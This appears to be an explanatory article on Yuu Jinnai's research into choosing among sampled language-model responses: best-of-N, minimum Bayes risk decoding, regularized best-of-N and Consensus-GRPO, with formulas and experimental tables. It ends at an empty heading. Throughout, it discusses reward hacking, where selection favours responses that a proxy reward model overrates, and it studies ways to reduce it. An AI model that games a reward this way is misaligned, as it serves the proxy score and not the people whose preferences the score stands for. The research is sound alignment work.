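# Yuu Jinnai on regularized best-of-N sampling and language-model alignment

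## Jinnai's career and two ways of choosing among sampled responses

Yuu Jinnai is a researcher at CyberAgent AI Lab in Tokyo, part of the Japanese internet company CyberAgent. Much of Jinnai's recent work concerns how to choose among the different responses a language model can write to the same prompt. A common method is to have a second model score the responses and pick the one with the highest score, but the scores are often unreliable. In 2024, Jinnai and three colleagues proposed regularized best-of-N sampling, which relies less on these scores.

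Jinnai started out in search algorithms, writing bachelor's and master's theses at the University of Tokyo (2015 and 2017) on parallel heuristic search, in which many processors share one search for a path or a plan. Alex Fukunaga supervised both. Jinnai continued studying from 2017 to 2020, according to researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers. During those years Jinnai worked with George Konidaris, Michael Littman and others on skill discovery in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Jinnai argued in *Skill Discovery with Well-Defined Objectives* that most skill-discovery methods had no clear relation to the agent's objective. The group's alternative, "covering options", builds skills that shorten the time a random walk needs to reach every state. Jinnai published articles on medical imaging in 2022 and started the current job in 2023. In April 2025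 Kodansha published Jinnai's textbook on heuristic search, which Jinnai says was written because there was no book on the subject in Japanese.

In this research, alignment means getting a language model to behave in ways that fit human values and preferences. Jinnai's *Language Model Alignment* lists four problems with it: annotation efficiency (human judgments are expensive to collect), reward hacking, evaluation methodology and cultural sensitivity. Reward hacking motivates the work on sampling.

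### Reward models and best-of-N sampling

Researchers start with a language model that can follow instructions but has not been tuned to human preferences. For each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses, called the reference policy, π_ref. To learn what people like, researchers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model on these choices to give any response y a score, R(x, y), which should be higher the more people would like the response. This model is called a proxy reward model because the choices are limited in number and partly inconsistent, so the score is only a stand-in for human preference.

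One use for the scores is further training. The standard objective, which Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) set out in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, is to find the policy π with the largest value of

average R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. Without the penalty, training would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

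Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the annotators' pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it adjusts π to increase

log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction compares how likely a response is under the new model with how likely it was under the old one. Training widens the gap in favour of the preferred response. Since π_ref is still in the formula, DPO also keeps the model tied to its starting point.

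Best-of-N sampling (BoN) draws N responses from π_ref, scores each one with R, and returns the response with the highest score, without changing the language model. Jinnai and colleagues count this simplicity as its first advantage. When preferences change, only the reward model needs an update, whereas DPO and similar methods have to retrain the language model, which is the most compute-intensive part. BoN also works on a black-box model, which a developer can query but not modify. In several earlier comparisons, it beat methods that retrain the model. However, it has to generate N responses for every answer.

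BoN has no penalty term, though. It is tied to the reference policy only because every candidate is sampled from that policy, and this constraint weakens as N grows. With N = 1, BoN is the reference policy. With a very large N, it will select the rare response whose score is most inflated. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while the quality it was supposed to measure stalls or falls.

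Two experiments show answers getting worse as N grows. In the first, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used prompted language models as simulated annotators, flipped a share of their labels at random, trained reward models on the results and ran BoN with each. With no flipped labels, more samples kept raising the win rate. Of the flip rates the team tried (17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which extra samples eventually made the answers worse, with quality peaking at an N of around 16. The team picked 25% because it produced this effect, so the figure alone proves little about real annotators. It has some support, though, because human annotators in earlier preference studies disagreed with one another about that often, as Jinnai and colleagues point out.

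Selection in *AlpacaFarm* also favoured longer answers. With reward models trained on real human preferences, the average answer grew from 479 characters at N = 4 to 565 at N = 16 and 680 at N = 128. People tend to prefer longer answers, but Dubois and colleagues found invented facts in the output of their preference-tuned systems and were unsure whether faithfulness had improved.

The second experiment used clean but scarce preference labels. Jinnai and colleagues trained small proxy reward models (Pythia-1B, an open model from 2023) on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 preference pairs. They judged the results with a gold reward model, a larger model trained on all 9,600 pairs that stands in for true human preference. The rank correlation between proxy and gold scores was 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 respectively, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Quality under the gold model rose with N at first, but with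 limited training data it fell once N passed 32. Because the judge was also a model trained on the same dataset, the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how soon a human reader would notice the decline.

Keeping N small reduces reward hacking, but it also gives up much of the improvement from BoN.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The other way of choosing needs no reward model. It came from decision theory by way of machine translation and speech recognition. Jinnai's *Introduction to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* explains the idea with a photo of a furry animal that is most likely a cat but could be a bear cub with an angry mother behind it. Acting on the most probable answer means petting it, while acting on the worst case means running away. Minimizing Bayes risk means weighing each possibility by its probability and how bad its consequences would be, which here leads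 to pulling a child back and taking a closer look.

For text, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws N responses, measures the similarity U between every pair, and returns the response y with the highest value of

(1/N) Σ U(y, y′), summed over all N samples y′.

This average similarity is the MBR objective. Each sample is both a candidate and a guess at what the right answer might look like. Suppose a model captions a photo six times and produces "A cat", "A black cat", "A black kitten", "A face of a black cat", "A cat with brown eyes" and "My cute little kitty". "A black cat" overlaps with most of the others, so it should score well under most measures of similarity, while "My cute little kitty" probably will not.

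The reason MBR decoding picks the most central sample is almost a matter of definition. Treat −U as a distance. The response with the highest average similarity is then the one with the smallest total distance to all the others, which statisticians call the medoid. (A mean could fall between the data points, where there might be no sentence at all. A medoid is always one of the points.)

The formula requires comparing each of the N responses with every other, which makes N(N − 1) comparisons, or 992 for 32 samples and 16,256 for 128. Doubling N doubles the generation work but roughly quadruples the comparisons. How much time these add depends on U. Translation researchers like to use neural metrics that run a sizeable network on every pair, and the comparisons then take most of the time. With a simple similarity between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), the comparisons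 add little time at this scale. Jinnai and colleagues needed 134 seconds to generate 128 responses on a modest GPU and about 2 seconds to compute their MBR values.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the central sample, often beats beam search in machine translation. Beam search is the standard method and builds a high-probability output piece by piece. In *Re-Evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2026) compared the two on transcribing and translating English and Japanese speech with the speech model Whisper and its derivatives. MBR decoding was more accurate in most of the settings but, by Jinnai's estimate, 10 to 100 times slower. Jinnai calls it "still an open question" why around a hundred samples should be enough when the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Jinnai also looked for evidence for the popular idea that MBR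 decoding smooths the model's probabilities over neighbouring sentences, and found none. Using only the nearest neighbours did not improve on ordinary MBR decoding, and the neighbours of the chosen output did not always have high probability.

### Making it cheaper, and bounding its error

The medoid view is useful in practice because statisticians already had fast algorithms for finding medoids. Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied one of these to text under the name adaptive MBR. The user sets a budget of comparisons. The algorithm first compares every candidate with a few randomly chosen samples and drops the worse half. It then compares the remaining candidates with about twice as many samples, drops the worse half again, and repeats this until the budget runs out or one candidate remains. It therefore uses few comparisons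 to rule out poor candidates and most of them to distinguish among the good ones.

Jinnai and Ariu tested adaptive MBR on translation, summarization and image captioning with 64 or 128 samples per input. It came close to the full method's quality with a quarter to an eighth of the comparisons. They describe this as a speed-up of 4 to 8 times, but that figure counts comparisons, not seconds, and generating the samples takes as much computation as before. In translation, adaptive MBR roughly matched the best earlier pruning method, even though they had tuned that method's settings on the test data. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a variant that discards its earlier comparisons after each round. Jinnai and Ariu expect the version they ran to do better, but they have no proof. Adaptive MBR also still takes many times more computation than beam search.

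A second result concerns how fast the choice improves as samples accumulate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, imagined an ideal decoder that could compare responses with the full distribution of what humans would write. They defined regret as the gap between the ideal decoder's choice and the actual MBR choice, both measured by expected similarity to human text. With n samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

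regret ≤ 3 √(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n) √(d log d) + 2 WD(P_human, P_model).

Here d is the number of dimensions in the embeddings. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by how dissimilar the two texts are. For large n, the improvement comes mainly from the first term, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples.

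The proof requires U to be an inner product of embeddings with at least four dimensions. This form also guarantees the smoothness the proof needs, meaning that swapping one comparison text for a similar one changes the score only a little. Some common similarity measures qualify. COMET and MetricX, two of the strongest neural metrics for translation, do not, so the theorem doesn't cover some of the settings where MBR decoding does best. The constants are also loose. For 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size, the middle term alone is about 20 at n = 128, although regret can never exceed 1. That term drops below 1 only at about 2,600 samples. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how fast quality improves with more samples than for any particular level of quality.

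The last term measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. It does not depend on n, so drawing more samples does not reduce it.

### Agreement as a training signal

Even a fast version of MBR decoding has to generate many responses for each prompt. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) moves this sampling into training. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a 2024 reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. The scores normally come from a reward model or some other external check. Consensus-GRPO instead uses each response's average similarity to its group, which is the MBR objective.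 It needs no reward model, human-written answers or preference labels, and the trained model generates one response per prompt.

The main experiments used two open models from 2024, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), and measured similarity with BLEURT, a learned metric. The translation column in the table averages COMET scores for translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German across both models. The summarization columns give ROUGE-Lsum, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, on 500 news articles. The JBBQ columns show the share of 500 questions answered correctly on a Japanese multiple-choice test of social bias, here covering disability, gender identity, physical appearance and sexual orientation. In the "self-rewarding" row, the model graded its own responses during GRPO training.

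| Method | Translation | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral | JBBQ, Llama | JBBQ, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.616 | 0.362 | 0.231 | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Self-rewarding GRPO | 0.714 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 46.0% | 27.4% |
| MBR decoding | 0.711 | 0.365 | 0.247 | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Consensus-GRPO | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.247 | 49.0% | 34.4% |

A single generation from the trained model did as well as MBR decoding or better, though MBR decoding took 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons per input in the translation tests. A variant that drops both the division by the standard deviation and GRPO's adjustment for response length reached 0.748 in translation. According to Ichihara and colleagues, the trained model can beat MBR decoding because training changes what the model produces, while MBR decoding can only choose among the base model's outputs.

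Some of the translation gain does not come from agreement, since GRPO with purely random rewards also raised the score from 0.616 to 0.638. Self-rewarding looks competitive in that column, but it depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt, and its average fell from 0.707 to 0.465 with another prompt. On JBBQ, the one-point lead over MBR decoding for Llama is five questions, too few to be strong evidence. The gains over the base models are more convincing, although both models still got more than half the questions wrong. In a wider test on summaries, the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse after training.

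Training and evaluating Consensus-GRPO for the summarization task took about 5 hours on one A100 GPU, while MBR decoding took about 2 hours for every 500 articles. Consensus-GRPO therefore saves time overall after roughly 1,300 articles.

MBR decoding and Consensus-GRPO both depend on a model's good answers resembling one another and its mistakes varying. If most samples share an error, the medoid will usually contain it too, and drawing more samples only makes that choice more stable. This is what the Wasserstein term in the 2025 bound means in practice. Training can make the problem worse by building the shared error into the model, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that their method may "faithfully distill these shortcomings into the policy". Stereotypes are the sort of mistake that many samples would share. The JBBQ scores suggest that agreement helped more often than it hurt, but when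 most samples give a stereotyped answer, training rewards that answer. A reward model has errors of its own, but it brings in human judgments from outside the language model. This is a reason to add its score to the agreement score, as regularized best-of-N sampling does.

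## Regularized best-of-N sampling and its first experiments

Regularized best-of-N sampling (RBoN) samples and scores responses as BoN does. It then subtracts a penalty from each score and returns the response with the highest value of

R(x, y) − β · (distance of y from π_ref).

This is the KL-penalized training objective, applied when choosing a response. Training adjusts a probability distribution, but RBoN picks one response from a list, so it needs a way to measure how far a single response is from a distribution. Jinnai and colleagues represent the choice of y as a point mass, a distribution π_y that gives y a probability of 1 and every other response a probability of 0. The two versions of RBoN differ in how they measure the distance between this point mass and the reference policy.

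### RBoN-KL: a penalty from probabilities

RBoN-KL keeps the KL divergence from training. For a point mass,

KL(π_y ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_y(y′) log [π_y(y′) / π_ref(y′ | x)], summed over all possible responses y′.

Every term except the one for y itself is zero, because π_y gives the other responses no probability. In the remaining term π_y(y) = 1, so the sum reduces to log [1 / π_ref(y | x)], or −log π_ref(y | x). RBoN-KL therefore returns the response with the highest value of

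R(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x).

When β = 0, RBoN-KL is the same as BoN. As β goes to infinity, the reward stops mattering, and RBoN-KL returns whichever of the N responses the language model was most likely to write. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token can only lower it, so a large β also tends to favour short responses.

RBoN-KL has a closer link to training than the shared penalty. The policy that maximizes the training objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β), and its most probable response is the one that maximizes the RBoN-KL formula. RBoN-KL looks for that response among N samples, without any training. It always returns a single response, whereas a trained model still produces a range of them. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, 2025) later extended RBoN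 to a stochastic version with a worst-case guarantee.

### MBR-BoN: a penalty from similarity

MBR-BoN replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, where C(y, y′) is the cost of moving probability from y to y′. Finding the cheapest plan for the move is normally an optimization problem, because probability from several starting points can go to several destinations. Here all of it starts at y, and the destination is the set of N samples, each of which must receive 1/N. Only one plan does this, so there is nothing to optimize and the distance is the average cost:

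WD(π_y, samples) = (1/N) Σ C(y, y′), summed over all N samples y′.

Jinnai and colleagues set C = −U, so that moving probability between similar texts is cheap. The distance is then the MBR objective with a minus sign, and subtracting β times the distance means adding β times the MBR objective. MBR-BoN returns the response with the highest value of

R(x, y) + β · (1/N) Σ U(y, y′).

("Distance" is a loose word here, since −U is negative for similar texts. Setting C = 1 − U would fix this for most pairs and would change every response's penalty by the same amount, so the choice would stay the same.)

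With β = 0, MBR-BoN is again BoN, and as β goes to infinity it becomes MBR decoding. RBoN-KL instead becomes picking the most probable response, which MBR decoding has beaten on many text-generation tasks, so setting β too high should do less damage in MBR-BoN. Like BoN, MBR-BoN needs only the sampled texts from the language model, so it works on a black-box model.

An invented example shows what β does. Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt. A, B and C are close in meaning, with similarities of 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.85 for B and C. D has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others, and every response has a similarity of 1 to itself. The MBR objective of A is (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.725.

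| Response | Reward | MBR objective | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.725 | 0.983 | **1.345** | 2.070 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.7375 | 0.969 | 1.338 | **2.075** |
| C | 0.55 | 0.7125 | 0.906 | 1.263 | 1.975 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.400 | **1.000** | 1.200 | 1.600 |

BoN returns D. A overtakes D when 0.62 + 0.725β exceeds 0.80 + 0.40β, which happens at a β of about 0.55. B is slightly more central than A and overtakes it at β = 1.6, after which MBR-BoN makes the same choice as MBR decoding. C never wins because B has both a higher reward and a higher MBR objective. Between 0.55 and 1.6, the penalty is large enough to rule out D, but MBR-BoN still picks A, which has the highest reward of the three similar responses.

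Whether A is a better choice than D depends on what D is. The penalty prevents reward hacking if D is an odd answer that the reward model overrates, but it wrongly discards D if D is a rare but excellent answer, such as the one correct solution to a problem that the language model usually gets wrong. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because D has a high reward and a low similarity in both. Choosing β therefore means deciding in advance how far to trust the reward model when it gives a high reward to an answer unlike the language model's typical one.

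### From two methods to one

The first version of the paper, from April 2024, presented RBoN-KL and RBoN-WD as the two instances of a general method. The paper appeared at an ICML workshop that year as *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*. By the time Jinnai and colleagues published it at NAACL in April 2025, they had put the MBR objective in the title, renamed RBoN-WD to MBR-BoN, and moved RBoN-KL to an appendix.

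They give two theoretical reasons for preferring the Wasserstein distance. The much stronger one is that KL divergence doesn't account for meaning, so it treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as completely different responses, while a similarity measure gives them nearly the same score. When a model can express one idea in many ways, it divides the probability among all the wordings, and each can look unlikely even if the idea is the model's usual answer.

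The weaker reason is that KL divergence is hard to estimate from a small sample. The number of samples needed for a reliable lower bound can grow exponentially with the divergence. This is an obstacle when only samples are available, but RBoN-KL's penalty is −log π_ref(y | x), which anyone with access to the reference model's probabilities can compute exactly.

Jinnai and colleagues give an example in which they report the KL divergence for 128 Mistral responses to one question, about famous actors who started on Broadway. It ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a mean of 1,854. A range this wide would make β hard to set, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with the settings of the main experiments. Those experiments capped responses at 256 tokens, so a value of 5,870 would mean an average of about 23 per token, or a probability of roughly one in nine billion for each. They also sampled only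 from the most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, so they would never pick tokens that rare. Either the example used other settings or the figure is not simply −log π_ref(y | x), but the argument about wording does not depend on the figure.

### What the similarity penalty measures

Jinnai and colleagues measure similarity as the cosine between two sentence embeddings, which they compute with MPNet, a small open model. This choice makes the MBR objective simpler than it looks. If e(y) is the embedding of y, scaled to length 1, the cosine is the dot product e(y) · e(y′). The average of these dot products is

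(1/N) Σ e(y) · e(y′) = e(y) · m,

where m is the mean of the N embeddings. So there is no need to compare every pair. A program can compute m once and take one dot product per response, so the cost grows in proportion to N, not to its square. The comparisons were already quick at N = 128, but the saving would matter with many thousands of samples.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, used the same idea in machine translation. The metric COMET turns each text into an embedding and then runs a further network on the results, so averaging the embeddings first gives only an approximation, though a good one. With 1,024 samples per sentence, averaging reduced comparison time from 23.1 to 1.1 seconds. Average quality on a separate metric fell from 74.93 to 74.67, still above beam search at 73.17.

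The mean embedding is also relevant to one of the paper's main pieces of evidence. To show that the MBR objective measures closeness to the reference policy, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts. They reduced the responses' embeddings to their 2, 5 or 10 principal components, the directions in which the responses vary most, and measured each response's distance from the centre. The correlation between this distance and the MBR objective was −0.57 with 2 components, −0.75 with 5 and −0.85 with 10.

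For this similarity measure, most of that correlation is built in. The squared distance between an embedding of length 1 and the mean is

‖e(y) − m‖² = 1 + ‖m‖² − 2 e(y) · m,

and the last term contains the MBR objective. Among responses to the same prompt, the squared distance in the full embedding space is therefore perfectly correlated with the MBR objective, at −1. The reported figures are weaker because they use only a few components and a different distance (the sum of the absolute coordinates), and they get closer to −1 as more components go in. They confirm the algebra more than they test a hypothesis. A similar check on German–English translation is more informative because it used COMET as the similarity measure. The correlations there were weaker, from −0.39 to −0.67, though the embeddings came from COMET too.

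In the same analysis, log-probability was almost unrelated to distance from the centre, with correlations of at most 0.1. This result does not follow from the algebra. It means that the two penalties favour different responses, but a judge would have to evaluate the responses to show whether the similarity penalty favours better ones.

### The experiments

The main experiments used two open models from 2023, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Dolly (3 billion). Jinnai and colleagues tested on 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and 1,000 from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They sampled up to 128 responses per prompt and used the same responses for every method.

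The experiments used three open reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, as proxies and a fourth, Eurus, as the gold reward model. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, so all three predicted Eurus's rankings only roughly.

For each dataset, Jinnai and colleagues tried β values from 0.000001 to 20 on 1,000 separate prompts and kept the one that did best under Eurus at N = 128. The table gives the values from an early version of the paper, which still covered both methods.

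| Model and prompts | MBR-BoN, SHP-Large | MBR-BoN, SHP-XL | MBR-BoN, OASST | RBoN-KL, SHP-Large | RBoN-KL, SHP-XL | RBoN-KL, OASST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dolly, AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

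For RBoN-KL, the best β was zero in half of the twelve settings, meaning no amount of penalty improved on BoN. Most of the other values were tiny. At β = 10⁻⁶, even the full gap between 627 and 5,870 would change a response's total by only 0.005. The early version found that RBoN-KL helped on the harmlessness prompts, but the published paper describes its improvement over BoN as marginal overall.

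MBR-BoN scored higher than BoN under Eurus in a wide range of settings, and its chosen β was never zero. With OASST and Mistral it was always 20, the top of the range, so a still larger value might have done better. β multiplies a similarity that cannot exceed 1, so a reward model whose scores are ten times as spread out needs a β ten times as large for the same effect. Values of β are therefore comparable only within one reward model, and OASST had the highest correlation with Eurus of the three proxies despite its large β. With SHP-Large and Mistral, the best β was 0.05 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, probably because SHP-Large's scores are a poorer guide to what is harmless than to what is helpful.

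Tests with different judges give better evidence that the penalty works by correcting a bad proxy. Jinnai and colleagues reran the AlpacaFarm comparison, using each of the three proxies in turn to select responses and the remaining reward models, plus PairRM, to judge them. MBR-BoN beat BoN except when the proxy and the judge were highly correlated. SHP-Large and SHP-XL, which came from the same training procedure, had a correlation of 0.66. When one selected responses and the other judged them, the best β was close to 0 and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. SHP-Large had lower correlations with OASST (0.29) and PairRM (0.20), and when it selected responses and either of those judged them, the best β was between 0.1 and 1.

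Results with the small Pythia reward models that Jinnai and colleagues trained on AlpacaFarm preferences fit the same pattern. MBR-BoN had a large advantage over BoN when N was large and the proxy was poor, but it only matched BoN with the proxy trained on 4,000 preference pairs. There is much less reason to use the penalty when a better reward model is available.

MBR-BoN benefited from tuning that BoN did not get. Jinnai and colleagues used Eurus, the gold reward model, both to choose β and to evaluate the results, so β was already fitted to Eurus's scores even though the test prompts were new. A developer would have no gold reward model and would have to collect some human judgments instead. A small number may be enough, since MBR-BoN still beat BoN when the tuning set was cut from 1,000 prompts to 10. However, the researchers ran this analysis after the main experiments and still used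 Eurus for the ten prompts, and human judgments would be noisier. A developer could also use those judgments to pick a better N for plain BoN.

Jinnai and colleagues list the need for a tuning set as a drawback, but note that trying a new β takes no training, unlike in DPO. They also acknowledge that the study has no human evaluation. This omission matters more here than in most such comparisons, because the paper starts from the premise that reward models are unreliable, and Eurus is a reward model.

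### Using the chosen responses for training

Jinnai and colleagues also used MBR-BoN to produce training data for DPO, so that the trained model would need to write only one response per prompt. They drew 128 responses to each training prompt from Mistral and scored them with OASST. They then built two datasets of response pairs, one with MBR-BoN's selection as the preferred response and the other with BoN's. In both, the rejected response was the one with the lowest reward. They trained Mistral on each dataset with LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

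Eurus scored the models trained on MBR-BoN's selections higher than those trained on BoN's. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o also favoured the MBR-BoN models when it graded responses to 300 test prompts per dataset on a scale of 1 to 10. Its agreement with Eurus averaged 0.71 on AlpacaFarm and 0.75 on hh-rlhf. GPT-4o played no part in selecting the training data, so its grades make it less likely that the gain is specific to Eurus. Jinnai and colleagues tested only DPO and left other ways of training on preferences to future work.

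## Why a penalty should help, and how much it helped in later tests

The 2024 paper took its penalties from those used in training, but did not explain why subtracting a distance from an unreliable score should lead to better choices. Ichihara, Jinnai and five colleagues offered an explanation in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) and tested both versions of RBoN with more reward models.

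### The worst-case argument

Suppose the true reward of a response is R(x, y) − ΔR(x, y), where ΔR is the amount by which the proxy overrates it. Nobody knows ΔR, but assume that it belongs to some limited set of possible errors. A cautious developer could then judge each policy by its average true reward under the most damaging error in the set, and choose the policy that does best on this test. If the penalty is convex, subtracting it from the reward comes to the same thing:

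max over π of [average R − penalty(π)] = max over π of min over ΔR of [average (R − ΔR)].

Each penalty has its own set of errors, and a larger β makes the set larger.

For the KL penalty, the set contains every ΔR for which the average of exp(ΔR / β), over responses drawn from π_ref, is at most 1. This allows large errors on rare responses and only small ones on common responses. The proxy can overrate a response with probability p by at most β log(1/p). With β = 1, that is 0.7 for a response the model writes half the time and 6.9 for one it writes once in a thousand attempts. The limit equals −β log π_ref(y | x), which is the RBoN-KL penalty. (This half of the argument adapts a 2022 result by Rob Brekelmans and colleagues on reinforcement learning.)

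For the Wasserstein penalty, the condition is

|ΔR(x, y) − ΔR(x, y′)| ≤ C(y, y′) for every pair of responses,

with β multiplying the error afterwards. The reward model may be badly wrong, but it has to be about equally wrong about similar responses. Only the error relative to the average matters, because overrating every response by the same amount would not change the choice. In the invented example with responses A to D, set C = 1 − U and β = 1. The worst case for D is that the proxy overrates it by 0.8 more than the other three. That is 0.6 above the average error, and it cuts D's reward from 0.80 to 0.20. A's worst case only cuts its reward from 0.62 to 0.345, so A is the safer choice, and MBR-BoN picks it.

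Ichihara and colleagues state their theorems for stochastic versions, SRBoN-KL and SRBoN-WD, which find the best probability distribution over responses and then draw one response from it. They say the guarantees do not apply directly to the original RBoN. The guarantees still partly carry over, because the equality holds for each policy separately, including a policy that always returns the same response. RBoN therefore picks the single response with the best worst case, but randomizing among several responses can have an even better worst case.

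The proof of the Wasserstein theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the experiments use cosine distance, which violates it. For example, three embeddings at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees have distances of 0.5 between neighbours but 1.5 between the outer two, more than the 1.0 the inequality would allow. Without the triangle inequality, reward minus penalty is still a lower bound on the worst case but may not equal it.

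It matters more whether real reward errors fall within these sets, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge they did not check. Some errors may fall outside the Wasserstein set. If a reward model overrates long or heavily formatted answers, its errors can differ a lot between two answers with the same meaning, even though sentence embeddings would place those answers close together. A large enough β covers even these errors, but MBR-BoN is then close to MBR decoding and hardly uses the reward.

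### Win rates against best-of-N

The tests used Mistral, 128 responses per prompt and the same three sets of prompts as before, with Eurus again as the gold reward model. Ichihara and colleagues added PairRM and a stronger model, RM-Mistral-7B, to the three earlier proxies. They chose β for each method using Eurus's scores on 1,000 training prompts.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which Eurus scored each method's choice above BoN's, with ties counting as half a win. The rows are ordered by how closely the proxy agreed with Eurus, from least to most. "Random" picks one of the samples at random, and the last column shows a length-based method described below.

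| Prompts and proxy | Rank correlation with Eurus | Random | MBR decoding | MBR-BoN | RBoN-KL | SRBoN-KL | Length-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 46.9 | 42.3 | 54.8 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 54.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 | 20.9 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 28.0 | 50.1 |
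| Helpfulness, PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 50.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 50.2 |
| Harmlessness, PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 50.0 |
| Harmlessness, OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 20.5 | 52.2 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 49.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 47.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
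| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 44.9 | 13.4 | 52.7 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 50.8 |
| Harmlessness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 5.5 | 51.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 4.7 | 50.8 |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 50.2 |

MBR-BoN helped most where the proxy was worst. On the harmlessness prompts, the rankings from the proxy SHP-Large were almost unrelated to Eurus's, and a random response beat BoN's choice 52.7% of the time. MBR decoding, which ignores the reward, beat BoN 57.4% of the time, and MBR-BoN did so 62.2% of the time, so even this proxy seems to have helped once the penalty limited its influence.

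On AlpacaFarm, MBR-BoN won between 49.0% and 50.7% of the time. With 805 prompts, the standard error is up to 1.8 percentage points, so these results are hard to distinguish from no effect. With RM-Mistral-7B, the strongest proxy, MBR-BoN scored 49.9% on all three datasets, so the tuned penalty did not help but did almost no harm. Ichihara and colleagues report similar overall results with Qwen2.5, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters.

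SRBoN-WD, the stochastic counterpart of MBR-BoN, stayed close to BoN everywhere, between 49.5% and 51.2%. Its formula may explain why it missed the large gains. When the N samples are used to approximate the reference policy, the best distribution is equivalent to drawing one sample at random, then switching to the response that maximizes reward minus β times the distance from that sample. If β is large, the distance penalty outweighs any gain in reward from switching, so SRBoN-WD becomes random sampling. MBR-BoN with a large β instead becomes MBR decoding, which beat random sampling in every row of the table.

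### Why the KL versions did badly

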